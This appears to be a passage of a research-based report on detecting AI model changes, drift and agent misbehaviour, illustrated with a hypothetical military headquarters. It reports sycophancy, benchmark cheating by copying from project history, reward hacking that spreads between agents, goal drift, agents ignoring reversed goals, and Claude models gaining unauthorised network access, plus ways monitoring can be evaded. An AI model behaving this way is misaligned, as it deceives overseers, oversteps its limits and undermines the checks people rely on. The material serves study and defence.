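Staff may not know there are two versions to compare, because a supplier can change a model without telling anyone, for example by storing its weights less precisely to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test for such changes that needs no behaviour score. The test checks whether two sets of answers to the same prompts could have come from the same model.

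The test counts the positions at which two answers have the same word fragment. Suppose two answers from the earlier collection match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two from the later collection also match at 12, and an earlier and a later answer match at only 9. The distance between the collections is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. A computer shuffles the answers between the two collections many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a distance of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the model has changed.

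With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for reduced precision and for watermarks, which are hidden patterns that mark text as AI-generated. It could also detect fine-tuning on computer code from the way a model continued Wikipedia articles. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. But the measured distance between two sets of answers was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on programming tasks, so a large distance is weak evidence of worse performance.

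*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, used such a test to show that one reseller's supposed GPT-5 differed from the official model. The paper warns that a pass covers only the answers sampled and does not certify that a reseller is supplying the right model.

A cheaper check uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible outputs. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and request one word fragment, together with the log-probabilities of the most likely fragments. The log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers average them and look for shifts. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

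They monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. Two providers replied that they could not share details. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also needs probabilities that only 23% of the services they could reach through one large marketplace returned.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes without needing probabilities. They search for prompts on which a model's two likeliest first words are almost tied. Even with random variation set to its minimum, repeated requests sometimes return one word and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that only one word appears. They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes: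 the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

A change in the answer to "x" would give the headquarters a reason to rerun its tests of behaviour, because the change doesn't show how the model now ranks strikes. A supplier could evade the check by recognising the query and sending it to the old version. The check is also little use for an announced update, because almost any update will trigger it.

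### Finding behaviour nobody listed

Behavioural Shift Auditing requires someone to choose which behaviour to test, and model equality testing shows only that something has changed. Other methods try to describe the difference. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a language model reads both versions' answers to 1,000 real user prompts, lists the differences, and groups the recurring ones into statements that one model does something more than the other. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) adds a check in which another model uses each statement to judge which version wrote answers that weren't used to produce it. If the statement doesn't help the model tell the versions apart, the difference was probably a coincidence.

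*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents, whose behaviour includes actions as well as answers. It splits each agent's work into single actions, such as searching a file. A language model summarises what each action did and why, leaving out details of the particular task. The tool plots each summary as a point on a map, with similar actions close together, and highlights areas where one group of agents has many more points than the others. A person then reads a few actions from each area and decides whether they are a problem.

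The researchers used Hodoscope to compare models on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that the organisers have removed. MiniMax-M2.5 had an unusual cluster of actions in which it searched the project's history. The organisers had left the original code there, and the model was copying it. After the history was removed, its score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Four other models lost about 12 percentage points each.

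The researchers also used Hodoscope to find two kinds of cheating that others had already reported. In one, suspicious history searches made up 79 of 4,006 actions. Across the three benchmarks, a reviewer following the tool's suggested order would reach a confirmed problem within about four actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 in random order. An AI judge was less help, as Claude Opus 4.6 called one of the suspicious history searches routine until the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit.

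The headquarters could compare the old and new versions' actions on the same reports. It might find that the new version has stopped consulting the map database before naming a village. But Hodoscope is much less useful for finding bad behaviour that both versions share, which doesn't stand out in the comparison. Very rare behaviour may not form a visible cluster. Many of the differences will be harmless, so someone who understands the work has to judge them.

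### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 went through several kinds of checks before launch. OpenAI's account shows why they did not stop it:

| Check | What it covered | Why it did not stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality | None measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, and some high-stakes topics | They were not designed to find flattery |
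| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial |

The trial was a particularly weak safeguard because OpenAI judged the update partly by the same kind of user ratings it had used in training. If people reward agreement, training makes the model more agreeable, and the more agreeable model then scores better in the trial. A headquarters could make the same mistake by fine-tuning a model on officers' ratings and then asking officers whether they like the result.

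Sycophancy was a known risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models had a whole section on avoiding it. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The behaviour, which had looked popular in the small trial, therefore reached a very large number of people.

Behavioural Shift Auditing could probably have detected the change if someone had chosen sycophancy as the score. The headquarters could test for this without knowing what the convoy really was. Its staff would give each version the same patrol reports twice, once with a note that the commander suspects the convoy is hostile and once with a note that the commander thinks it is civilian. If the new version's ranking follows the note more often than the old version's did, the new version has become more sycophantic.

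A method that describes differences between versions might have revealed the flattery without anyone deciding in advance to look for it, but someone would still have had to act on the finding. OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong, and the company now says it will block a launch over such concerns even when the metrics look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an extra trial in which volunteers give direct feedback. A similar rule at the headquarters would let an experienced officer hold back a new version because its summaries seem too agreeable, while the staff write a test to find out whether they are.

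## Monitoring a system in use for drift

Staff can compare two versions of a model when they know or suspect that there are two. Usually, though, the headquarters has only one approved version in service, and staff need to know whether it works as well on this week's reports as it did on last month's.

### What can drift

The reports can change while their meaning stays the same. If the fighting moves from open country into a city, the headquarters starts receiving reports about tower blocks and underground car parks, though a lorry carrying rockets is as much of a threat as before. This is data drift, which statisticians also call covariate shift. It may do no harm if the model learned enough about cities in training.

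In a concept shift, the right answer to the same report changes. For example, three white lorries driving at night without lights may always have belonged to smugglers, until an enemy missile unit starts travelling the same way. Conversely, a ceasefire can mean that the armed men at a checkpoint stop being targets overnight, but a model with no information about the ceasefire still ranks a strike first.

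The system's outputs can also drift. The model might rank a strike first in 3% of cases in May and 6% in June. This is the easiest kind of drift to count, but it can have many causes. Perhaps the enemy is attacking more often and the rankings are right, or perhaps someone has edited the system prompt.

A concept shift is the hardest to detect, because the inputs and outputs can both stay the same. The reports about white lorries look the same as before, and the model still recommends watching them. The staff would discover the change only by finding out what the lorries were carrying.

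### The cumulative-sum detector

If the staff do find out whether each recommendation was harmful, they can use the cumulative-sum detector, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It updates a score after every decision, which avoids the dilution that a monthly count of harmful recommendations can cause. If the model got worse in the third week, for example, the monthly count would also include the two good weeks before it.

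The staff first choose two rates of harmful recommendations, one that is normal and one that would justify an alarm. Here the normal rate is 0.5% and the bad rate is 2%. Each result changes the score by the natural logarithm of its probability at the bad rate divided by its probability at the normal rate:

**harmful recommendation: ln(0.02 ÷ 0.005) = +1.386**

**harmless recommendation: ln(0.98 ÷ 0.995) = −0.0152**

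The score starts at zero and cannot fall below it. Without this floor, a long good period would build up a large negative score, and the detector would react slowly to a change. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 7.

At the normal rate, one recommendation in 200 is harmful. That one adds 1.386 to the score, but the 199 harmless ones subtract about 3.02, so the score keeps returning to zero. At the bad rate, one in 50 is harmful, and the 49 harmless ones subtract only 0.74. The score then rises by about 0.64 every 50 decisions, or 0.01284 per decision. It reaches the threshold of 7 after about 545 decisions (7 ÷ 0.01284), when the model has made about 11 harmful recommendations. A sudden cluster would trigger the alarm sooner, since six harmful recommendations in a row are enough.

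With a threshold of h, false alarms are on average at least eʰ decisions apart. For a threshold of 7, this minimum is about 1,100 decisions, or just over three days at 10,000 recommendations a month. The minimum holds for any pair of rates, but the actual average is often much longer. For the rates in this example, it is roughly 200,000 decisions, or 20 months.

| Threshold | Average decisions before detection | Harmful recommendations by then | Guaranteed average between false alarms | Approximate real average |
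|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 389 | 8 | 148 | 27,000 |
| 7 | 545 | 11 | 1,100 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 779 | 16 | 22,000 | 4 million |

Raising the threshold from 7 to 10 makes false alarms about 20 times rarer. But when the model does get worse, the alarm comes 234 decisions later, which is less than a day's work for the headquarters, and the model makes about five more harmful recommendations in that time. If officers catch 90% of them, the stricter threshold leads to an average of half an additional harmful action each time the model gets worse.

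The detector works best for the change it was set up to find. If the rate doubles to 1% instead of rising to 2%, the harmless results still subtract slightly more in total than the harmful ones add. The score then reaches 7 only when harmful results happen to cluster, which takes about 3,700 decisions on average. The staff could run several detectors, each set up for a different bad rate, though each would add some false alarms.

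Rare harm also takes much longer to detect. The headquarters allows only one dangerous recommendation in 10,000. If that rate rose to four in 10,000, a detector set for that increase would again need about 11 dangerous recommendations to reach a threshold of 7. Those would take about 27,500 decisions, or nearly three months, to accumulate, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then.

### Detectors with weaker assumptions

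The cumulative-sum detector requires the staff to specify both rates, and it counts every harmful recommendation equally. A conformal martingale needs neither rate and can use the size of each error. Suppose the model estimates how many vehicles are in a convoy, and patrols later count them. The staff have 99 past errors on file. If a new error is the fifth largest of the 100 errors, including itself, its p-value is about 0.05.

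As long as nothing has changed, the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, whatever the usual pattern of errors. This assumes only that the order of the cases carries no information. A gambler can therefore bet on low p-values, as in Behavioural Shift Auditing. One simple bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.05 multiplies it by 1.45 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. As in that test, raising an alarm only when wealth reaches 100 times its starting value limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

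A standard conformal martingale will raise an alarm for any change it can detect, including harmless ones. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe a version that adapts to mild changes in the inputs. It gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. If night-time reports rise from 10% to 40% of the total, each old night-time report counts four times as much as before, and each old daytime report counts two-thirds as much. The program estimates these weights as the data comes in. A second martingale examines only the inputs, and the two together help to identify the cause:

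| Input monitor | Main monitor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | The inputs changed, but the model copes |
| Alarm | Alarm | The inputs changed too much for the program to adapt |
| No alarm | Alarm | The right answers changed |

Prinster and colleagues illustrate this with a program that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A mild shift towards younger adults does no harm, because the program was trained on many such patients and their risk is easier to predict. A much older group of patients could make it unreliable. A new microbe that is especially severe in children would change the correct prediction for patients of the same age.

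In tests on three datasets, covering medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors, the method detected concept shifts after an average of 116 to 190 cases, while an earlier method that tracks errors directly needed 537 to 803. Both limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The advantage mostly disappeared when both could instead raise a false alarm every 20,000 cases on average. The newer method needed 102 to 156 cases and the earlier one 111 to 193, and the earlier one was slightly faster on the bicycle data. A headquarters that can tolerate an occasional false alarm would therefore gain less from the newer method.

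The experiments used numerical data and images, and the researchers leave language models and AI agents to future work. Their guarantee assumes that cases are independent while nothing is wrong. Military reports often come in bursts, as when ten patrols describe the same explosion, so false alarms could be more common than guaranteed. Like the cumulative-sum detector, the main monitor needs the true answer for every case, and only the input monitor can work without it.

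### Measuring drift in text

Text inputs are difficult to compare directly, because two reports can describe the same event in different words. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) uses embeddings to turn a collection of texts into a histogram. An algorithm sorts the baseline texts into clusters and records the centre of each. It then assigns every new text to the nearest centre and compares each cluster's share of the baseline texts with its share of the new ones.

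Suppose the headquarters' old reports fall into three clusters: 50% concern vehicles, 30% people on foot and 20% buildings. This week the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the old and new shares of cluster i, and mᵢ is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is:

**JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ ÷ mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ ÷ mᵢ)**

The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the old and new texts have no cluster in common. Here it is about 0.04, but with ten clusters and 100 new reports, random variation alone would produce about 0.016 on average. The staff should therefore find out how much the measure varies between ordinary weeks before they set an alarm.

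Gupta and colleagues tested several embedding methods on three collections of text. Word2Vec, an older method, was generally poor at detecting drift. Three newer methods did well, though none was consistently the best. Using more clusters made the measure more sensitive, but going beyond six to ten added little.

The same calculation works for the model's summaries, so the staff can monitor inputs and outputs without knowing the truth about any convoy. But it detects changes in subject matter better than it detects danger. The first snow of winter could produce a larger value than a new enemy tactic. Reports of an unfamiliar weapon have to be assigned to one of the existing clusters, and a few such reports will hardly change the shares. A summary that omits the words "identity unconfirmed" would probably stay in the same cluster as one that includes them.

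### When the truth comes late or never

In war, it can take weeks to learn the truth about a target. If every outcome took 30 days to reach the headquarters, the model would make 10,000 recommendations after a change before the detector received the first of their results. At a bad rate of 2%, 200 of them would be harmful. The detector would then need about 545 results, as before, so the wait for outcomes would lead to far more harm than the detector's own delay.

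The staff may also learn the outcomes of only some recommendations. If they learn one in 20, chosen at random, detection takes 20 times as many decisions, about 10,900. In practice the selection is far from random. A strike leaves wreckage and sometimes witnesses, whereas a decision to leave a convoy alone may produce no further information. The staff could then tell from the records whether the model recommends too many strikes, but not whether it misses threats. Investigations may also concentrate on places that journalists can reach.

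Even after an investigation, people may disagree about what happened, as with the farm workers whom the US military did not accept as civilians after the raid on al-Baghdadi. The detector's results depend on who decides such cases. If a headquarters recorded every dead man as a fighter, its error rate would look very low and the detector would not raise an alarm.

Keeping complete records does not guarantee that incidents are found quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed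 a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, which dated from January 2026. Anthropic identified it only in August, while gathering material for an outside evaluator.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It was possible because Anthropic had the transcripts and knew what traces to look for. A headquarters also has logs, but they do not record who was inside a building.

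### Substitutes for the truth

Until the true outcomes are known, staff can monitor quantities that tend to change when the model gets worse, such as the share of recommendations that officers override. If this share jumps from 1% to 5% in a week, someone should find out why. But it also depends on how many errors the officers catch. Suppose the model's error rate doubles from 1% to 2% while officers, who have come to trust it, go from catching 90% of errors to catching 45%. They still override 0.9% of recommendations, but the share of recommendations that are wrong and not caught rises 11-fold, from 0.1% to 1.1%.

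Overrides can also rise because a new commander is more cautious, or because officers disagree with good advice. Asking officers to explain each override would help separate these causes, but it takes time. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST warned that people tend to ignore automatic requests for feedback, or answer only when they are unhappy. A week without complaints might mean that the model is working well or that officers are too busy to complain.

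The staff can also run a second model on the same reports and count how often the two models disagree. A rise may mean that one of them has changed or that the reports have become harder, and the disagreements help the staff choose which cases people should examine. But agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right. If both models learned that white lorries mean smugglers, they will go on agreeing after the missile unit arrives.

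Staff can also mix in planted reports whose correct answers they already know. They can then check at once whether the model and its reviewers got them right, without the 30-day wait. With ten planted reports a day, however, the cumulative-sum detector would need about 55 days to detect a rise from 0.5% to 2%. Planted reports also go out of date. They will not include a tactic that the enemy adopted after they were written, and a ceasefire may change the correct answers. The model or the officers may also learn to recognise planted reports, and someone has to withdraw each one before it can lead to an actual order.

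Operators can also use planted cases to check that the monitor itself is working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest risk assessment, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in classifiers relevant to chemical and biological weapons. These classifiers are programs that flag or block dangerous content. If no alarms arrive, either nothing is wrong or the monitor may be switched off. Planting one case a day that should always trigger an alarm would usually show which.

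None of these signals can replace finding out what happened in a sample of real cases. If the headquarters investigated 20 randomly chosen recommendations a day, whether or not anyone had complained, it could estimate the error rate without relying on officers' trust or a second model. Collecting 545 results would still take about 27 days, plus the time each investigation takes. The sample would also need to include recommendations to do nothing.

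### Monitoring in practice

Rao and colleagues describe workshops held in April and May 2025 with more than 250 participants, including staff from what is now the Department of War. They also reviewed 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and effects on society. Human interaction accounted for a larger share of the problems participants raised than of those in the papers, which may mean that researchers have neglected it. It matters for the override rate, which cannot be interpreted without knowing how officers are behaving.

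Participants in the NIST study described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring. Some did not know whether anyone had recorded a baseline, how large a deviation should trigger a review, or what to do after finding an anomaly. One asked how to monitor a system in a secure environment that is cut off from outside networks. A classified headquarters has this problem because the supplier, which has the expertise and tools, cannot see the live data, and the staff who can see it may lack the expertise. The study collects problems and opinions rather than testing methods, so it is better evidence of what organisations find difficult than of what works.

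Even a supplier with the data and the expertise can take weeks to find a fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why some of Claude's answers got worse in August and September 2025. On 5 August, the company mistakenly began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, though it took longer to reach every platform.

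Two other faults overlapped with this one. A configuration error on 25 August sometimes made the models insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or make obvious errors in code. A software change also exposed a bug that could remove the most probable next word from consideration. Unrelated operations affected whether the bug appeared, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

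Users noticed the problem before Anthropic's tests detected it. Complaints began in early August, but they looked like normal variation until late in the month, when their number and persistence led Anthropic to investigate. Its evaluations had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, which made it hard to connect the complaints to any one change.

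An average over all users can hide such a fault. Suppose 5% of Sonnet 4's answers are normally poor, but 20% are poor when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.12%. But Anthropic's system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server. A headquarters could therefore have received many more poor answers than usual while the supplier's overall figures looked normal. The headquarters needs to monitor its own requests, and the supplier needs separate figures for each type of server.

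Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It said it still needs reports from users. In a headquarters, those reports would come from officers who are working under pressure and may not know what a good answer looks like.

A customer that cannot inspect a supplier's monitoring may have to rely on an outside reviewer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses, among other dangers, whether its models could cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by acting on aims their developers did not intend. The monitoring it describes includes automatic reviews of the models' work after the fact and measures that can block an action, such as running the model in an isolated environment. This difference matters to a military user because a later review cannot undo a missile launch.

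The evaluation organisation METR reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

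The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not test the monitoring itself. Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, though Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. If they are right about why the risk is low, the risk could rise when a more capable model replaces the current one, and a customer could not count on the supplier's monitoring to detect the increase.

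## Changes that happen without retraining

A model's weights can stay the same for a year while the system around it changes a great deal. In the earlier examples, people caused these changes by editing a prompt or lowering a setting. An AI agent can also cause them in its ordinary work, since it may keep records, write instructions for itself and read what other agents have written. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched "Agent Network", in which agents will scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent that retains information is no longer quite the system that testers examined, even if nobody has announced a change.

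Suppose the imaginary headquarters turns its model into such an agent. After every recommendation, the agent stores a note of the report, its ranking and the officers' reaction. When a new report arrives, a search program finds the most similar notes and adds them to the model's input.

### How one bad note alters later decisions

One night the agent ranks a strike first against an unidentified convoy. The convoy turns out to be carrying rockets, and the commander praises the advice. The agent stores a note: unidentified convoy at night, strike ranked first, rated excellent. A week later, a similar report arrives and the search program retrieves the note. The model follows the example and ranks a strike first again. An officer in a hurry approves, so the agent stores a second note. The search program retrieves both notes for the next such report, and the agent now habitually ranks a strike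 first because one guess happened to be right.

An experiment by Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, took a similar course. They simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test requests every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. The logs showed that, between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. This was a single simulation with few test requests, so it is weak evidence of how often such collapses happen. But a monitor that extended the trend from the first 50 rounds would have given no warning.

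The researchers also wrote memories by hand for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5, repeated what had worked before at the expense of the user or the business. They never did this without the memories. When a user had been shot, one medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more closely a new task resembles one stored in an agent's memory, the more closely the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. If the stored output is wrong, the agent may repeat the error and then store the new output as well.

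Other evidence can limit the damage from a distorted memory. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted distorted values in an agent's memory, which raised the agent's failure rate by 43 percentage points. The agent quoted the distorted record in 97% of its wrong answers. The increase was 68 points when nothing else supported the right answer, but 10 points when other records or images did. The headquarters should therefore keep the original patrol reports and have the agent consult them alongside its notes.

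Notes can also go wrong gradually. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can change the meaning of stored information. "One source reports a possible launcher" might become "possible launcher" and eventually "launcher".

### When every note is harmless

Memory can cause harm even if no entry is wrong. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has seen one employee receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. It summarises these amounts as a range. When a third employee asks what to expect, it promises £20,000.

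The effect of memory on an AI agent's behaviour is hard to measure because the agent's tasks also change over time. In one study, an email agent worked through old messages from Enron, an American energy company, written as the company approached collapse. Violations such as leaking private information accumulated with and without memory, partly because the messages became more sensitive.

To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved a copy of it after every 200 interactions and ran the same 40 requests with each copy, without storing the answers. They then repeated the requests with no memory. They counted a violation only if the answer was unsafe with memory and safe without it, and the unsafe content came from a stored item.

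In two simulated offices, the violation rate generally rose as memory grew. It reached about 30% to 50% for systems that searched widely across their whole history, but often stayed between 10% and 20% for a system that favoured recent entries. The researchers had chosen requests that caused violations in a pilot, so these are not rates for everyday use. With randomly chosen requests, the rate was lower but still rose as memory grew. The trend remained when the order of past interactions was shuffled, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its sequence.

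In a separate test, programming assistants were more likely to expose passwords after routine notes were added to their memory, in all seven combinations of model and platform. With the longest memory, GPT-5.4 exposed passwords in 10% of cases on one platform and 30% on the other. A headquarters therefore needs to test the model with the memory system it will use.

### Instructions and tools that agents write

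Some agents condense their experience into general strategies, or write tools and rearrange their own working steps. Shao and colleagues tested an agent that had summarised its strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. In a separate experiment, an optimisation program rearranged an agent's steps to improve its programming scores. The table shows how often each system refused harmful programming requests:

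| What changed | Before | After | After adding a caution to the instructions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stored strategies | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Working steps | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The rearranged steps produced three answers and combined them. The combining step sometimes favoured a detailed harmful answer over a simpler, safer one, though the rearrangement had looked harmless. At the headquarters, a strike plan usually contains more detail than advice to keep watching, so a similar step could favour strikes without anyone intending it.

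Agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it for a more sensitive one also acted unsafely, in 65.5% of cases on average across eight models. When the researchers hid malicious code in public software projects, the best of six models refused only 7.3% of the projects. An explicit instruction to check for danger raised that model's refusal rate to 69%.

### Goal drift

An agent on a long task can also depart from its assigned goal, which researchers call goal drift. In the first systematic study, *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage an investment fund to either maximise profits or minimise emissions. The models received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal but did not order them to switch. The researchers repeated each test with 20 random starting points and scored drift from 0 to 1, based on how the models invested the fund's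 money.

When the goal was stated simply, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling them that this was their only goal greatly reduced the drift. In a harder test, agents had to pursue a different goal temporarily and then return to the original. They often bought the right new investments but failed to sell the old ones. At the headquarters, an agent might similarly follow orders for new targets but leave old strike recommendations in the queue.

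Replacing the temporary phase with filler of the same length caused much less drift, while filling it with repeated examples of meaningless answers caused more. Length alone therefore did not explain the drift, and the agents seemed to copy patterns in their history. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant, so it is tentative.

Newer models resisted the same pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found essentially no drift over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, several also departed from the assigned goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. A headquarters that installs a better model should therefore test it both with the old agent's history and with no history.

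The researchers also reversed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Similarly, an agent with a long history of ranking strikes might keep ranking them after a ceasefire began. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes a related failure in which an agent acts on an outdated fact even though its input contains the update. One precaution is to store a constraint outside the conversation and check each planned movement against it, as *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) does for robot arms.

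In a second simulation, set in an emergency room, the agents had orders to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths gave them reasons to put the sickest first. Most of the newer models returned to the assigned goal after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Without such a handover, the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted under pressure, though neither had in the trading simulation. An agent that put the sickest first would count as drifting, even though many people would prefer that behaviour. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) similarly reports that agents were more likely to break instructions that conflicted with values such as privacy. A goal-drift score measures obedience, so someone still has to judge whether a departure from the goal was harmful.

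### Leaving the usual persona

Conversation can change a model's manner as well as its goal. Developers train chatbots to act as helpful assistants, but the underlying model can imitate many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. As with persona vectors, they found a direction by subtracting a model's average activations during the roles from its average during normal answers. The model's position along this direction measures how closely it is keeping to its assistant persona.

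The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 exchanges, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with programming and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. How close they were to the persona depended mainly on the user's latest message, so a plain technical question might bring them back to it.

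The models were more likely to answer a harmful question after moving away from the assistant persona, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Moving away was not always harmful, since a model playing an angel can be as far from that persona as one playing a demon. Most staff work resembles the technical conversations. But an exhausted officer who talks to the agent at night about soldiers killed that day could affect it very differently, and the agent might later produce a ranking in the same session.

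Someone with access to the activations can monitor the model's score along this direction while it runs. Lu and colleagues also prevented the score from falling below a typical value. For example, if the minimum is 5 and the score falls to 3, the program adds 2 units in the assistant direction. In two of the models, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts demanding a harmful persona, without lowering overall performance on four standard tests.

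### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents share their work, one agent's behaviour becomes part of another's input. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this, all preregistered, meaning that the designs and analyses were fixed before the data were collected. The experiments covered six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. About 80% of these agents used GPT-5.6-luna.

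Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing special code to pass the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Such cheating is reward hacking, but here it came from the agents' surroundings rather than from further training.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this higher rate to a sentence explaining that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Among agents that later saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

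In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. They may have learned from the record how to cheat, as well as that cheating was normal. A headquarters that catches a bad recommendation should therefore keep it out of the material that other agents read, although Vaid did not test whether this would stop the spread.

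Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours but not whether it had been accepted or rejected. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings, the share ended at 12%. On a second programming problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

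After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already labelled it as accepted. At the headquarters, a checking program might reject any summary that leaves the "identity" field blank. If one agent enters "hostile" without evidence and the program accepts the summary, other agents could copy this before an officer notices.

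The models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so one result is not enough to rank the companies. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

### When no agent takes responsibility

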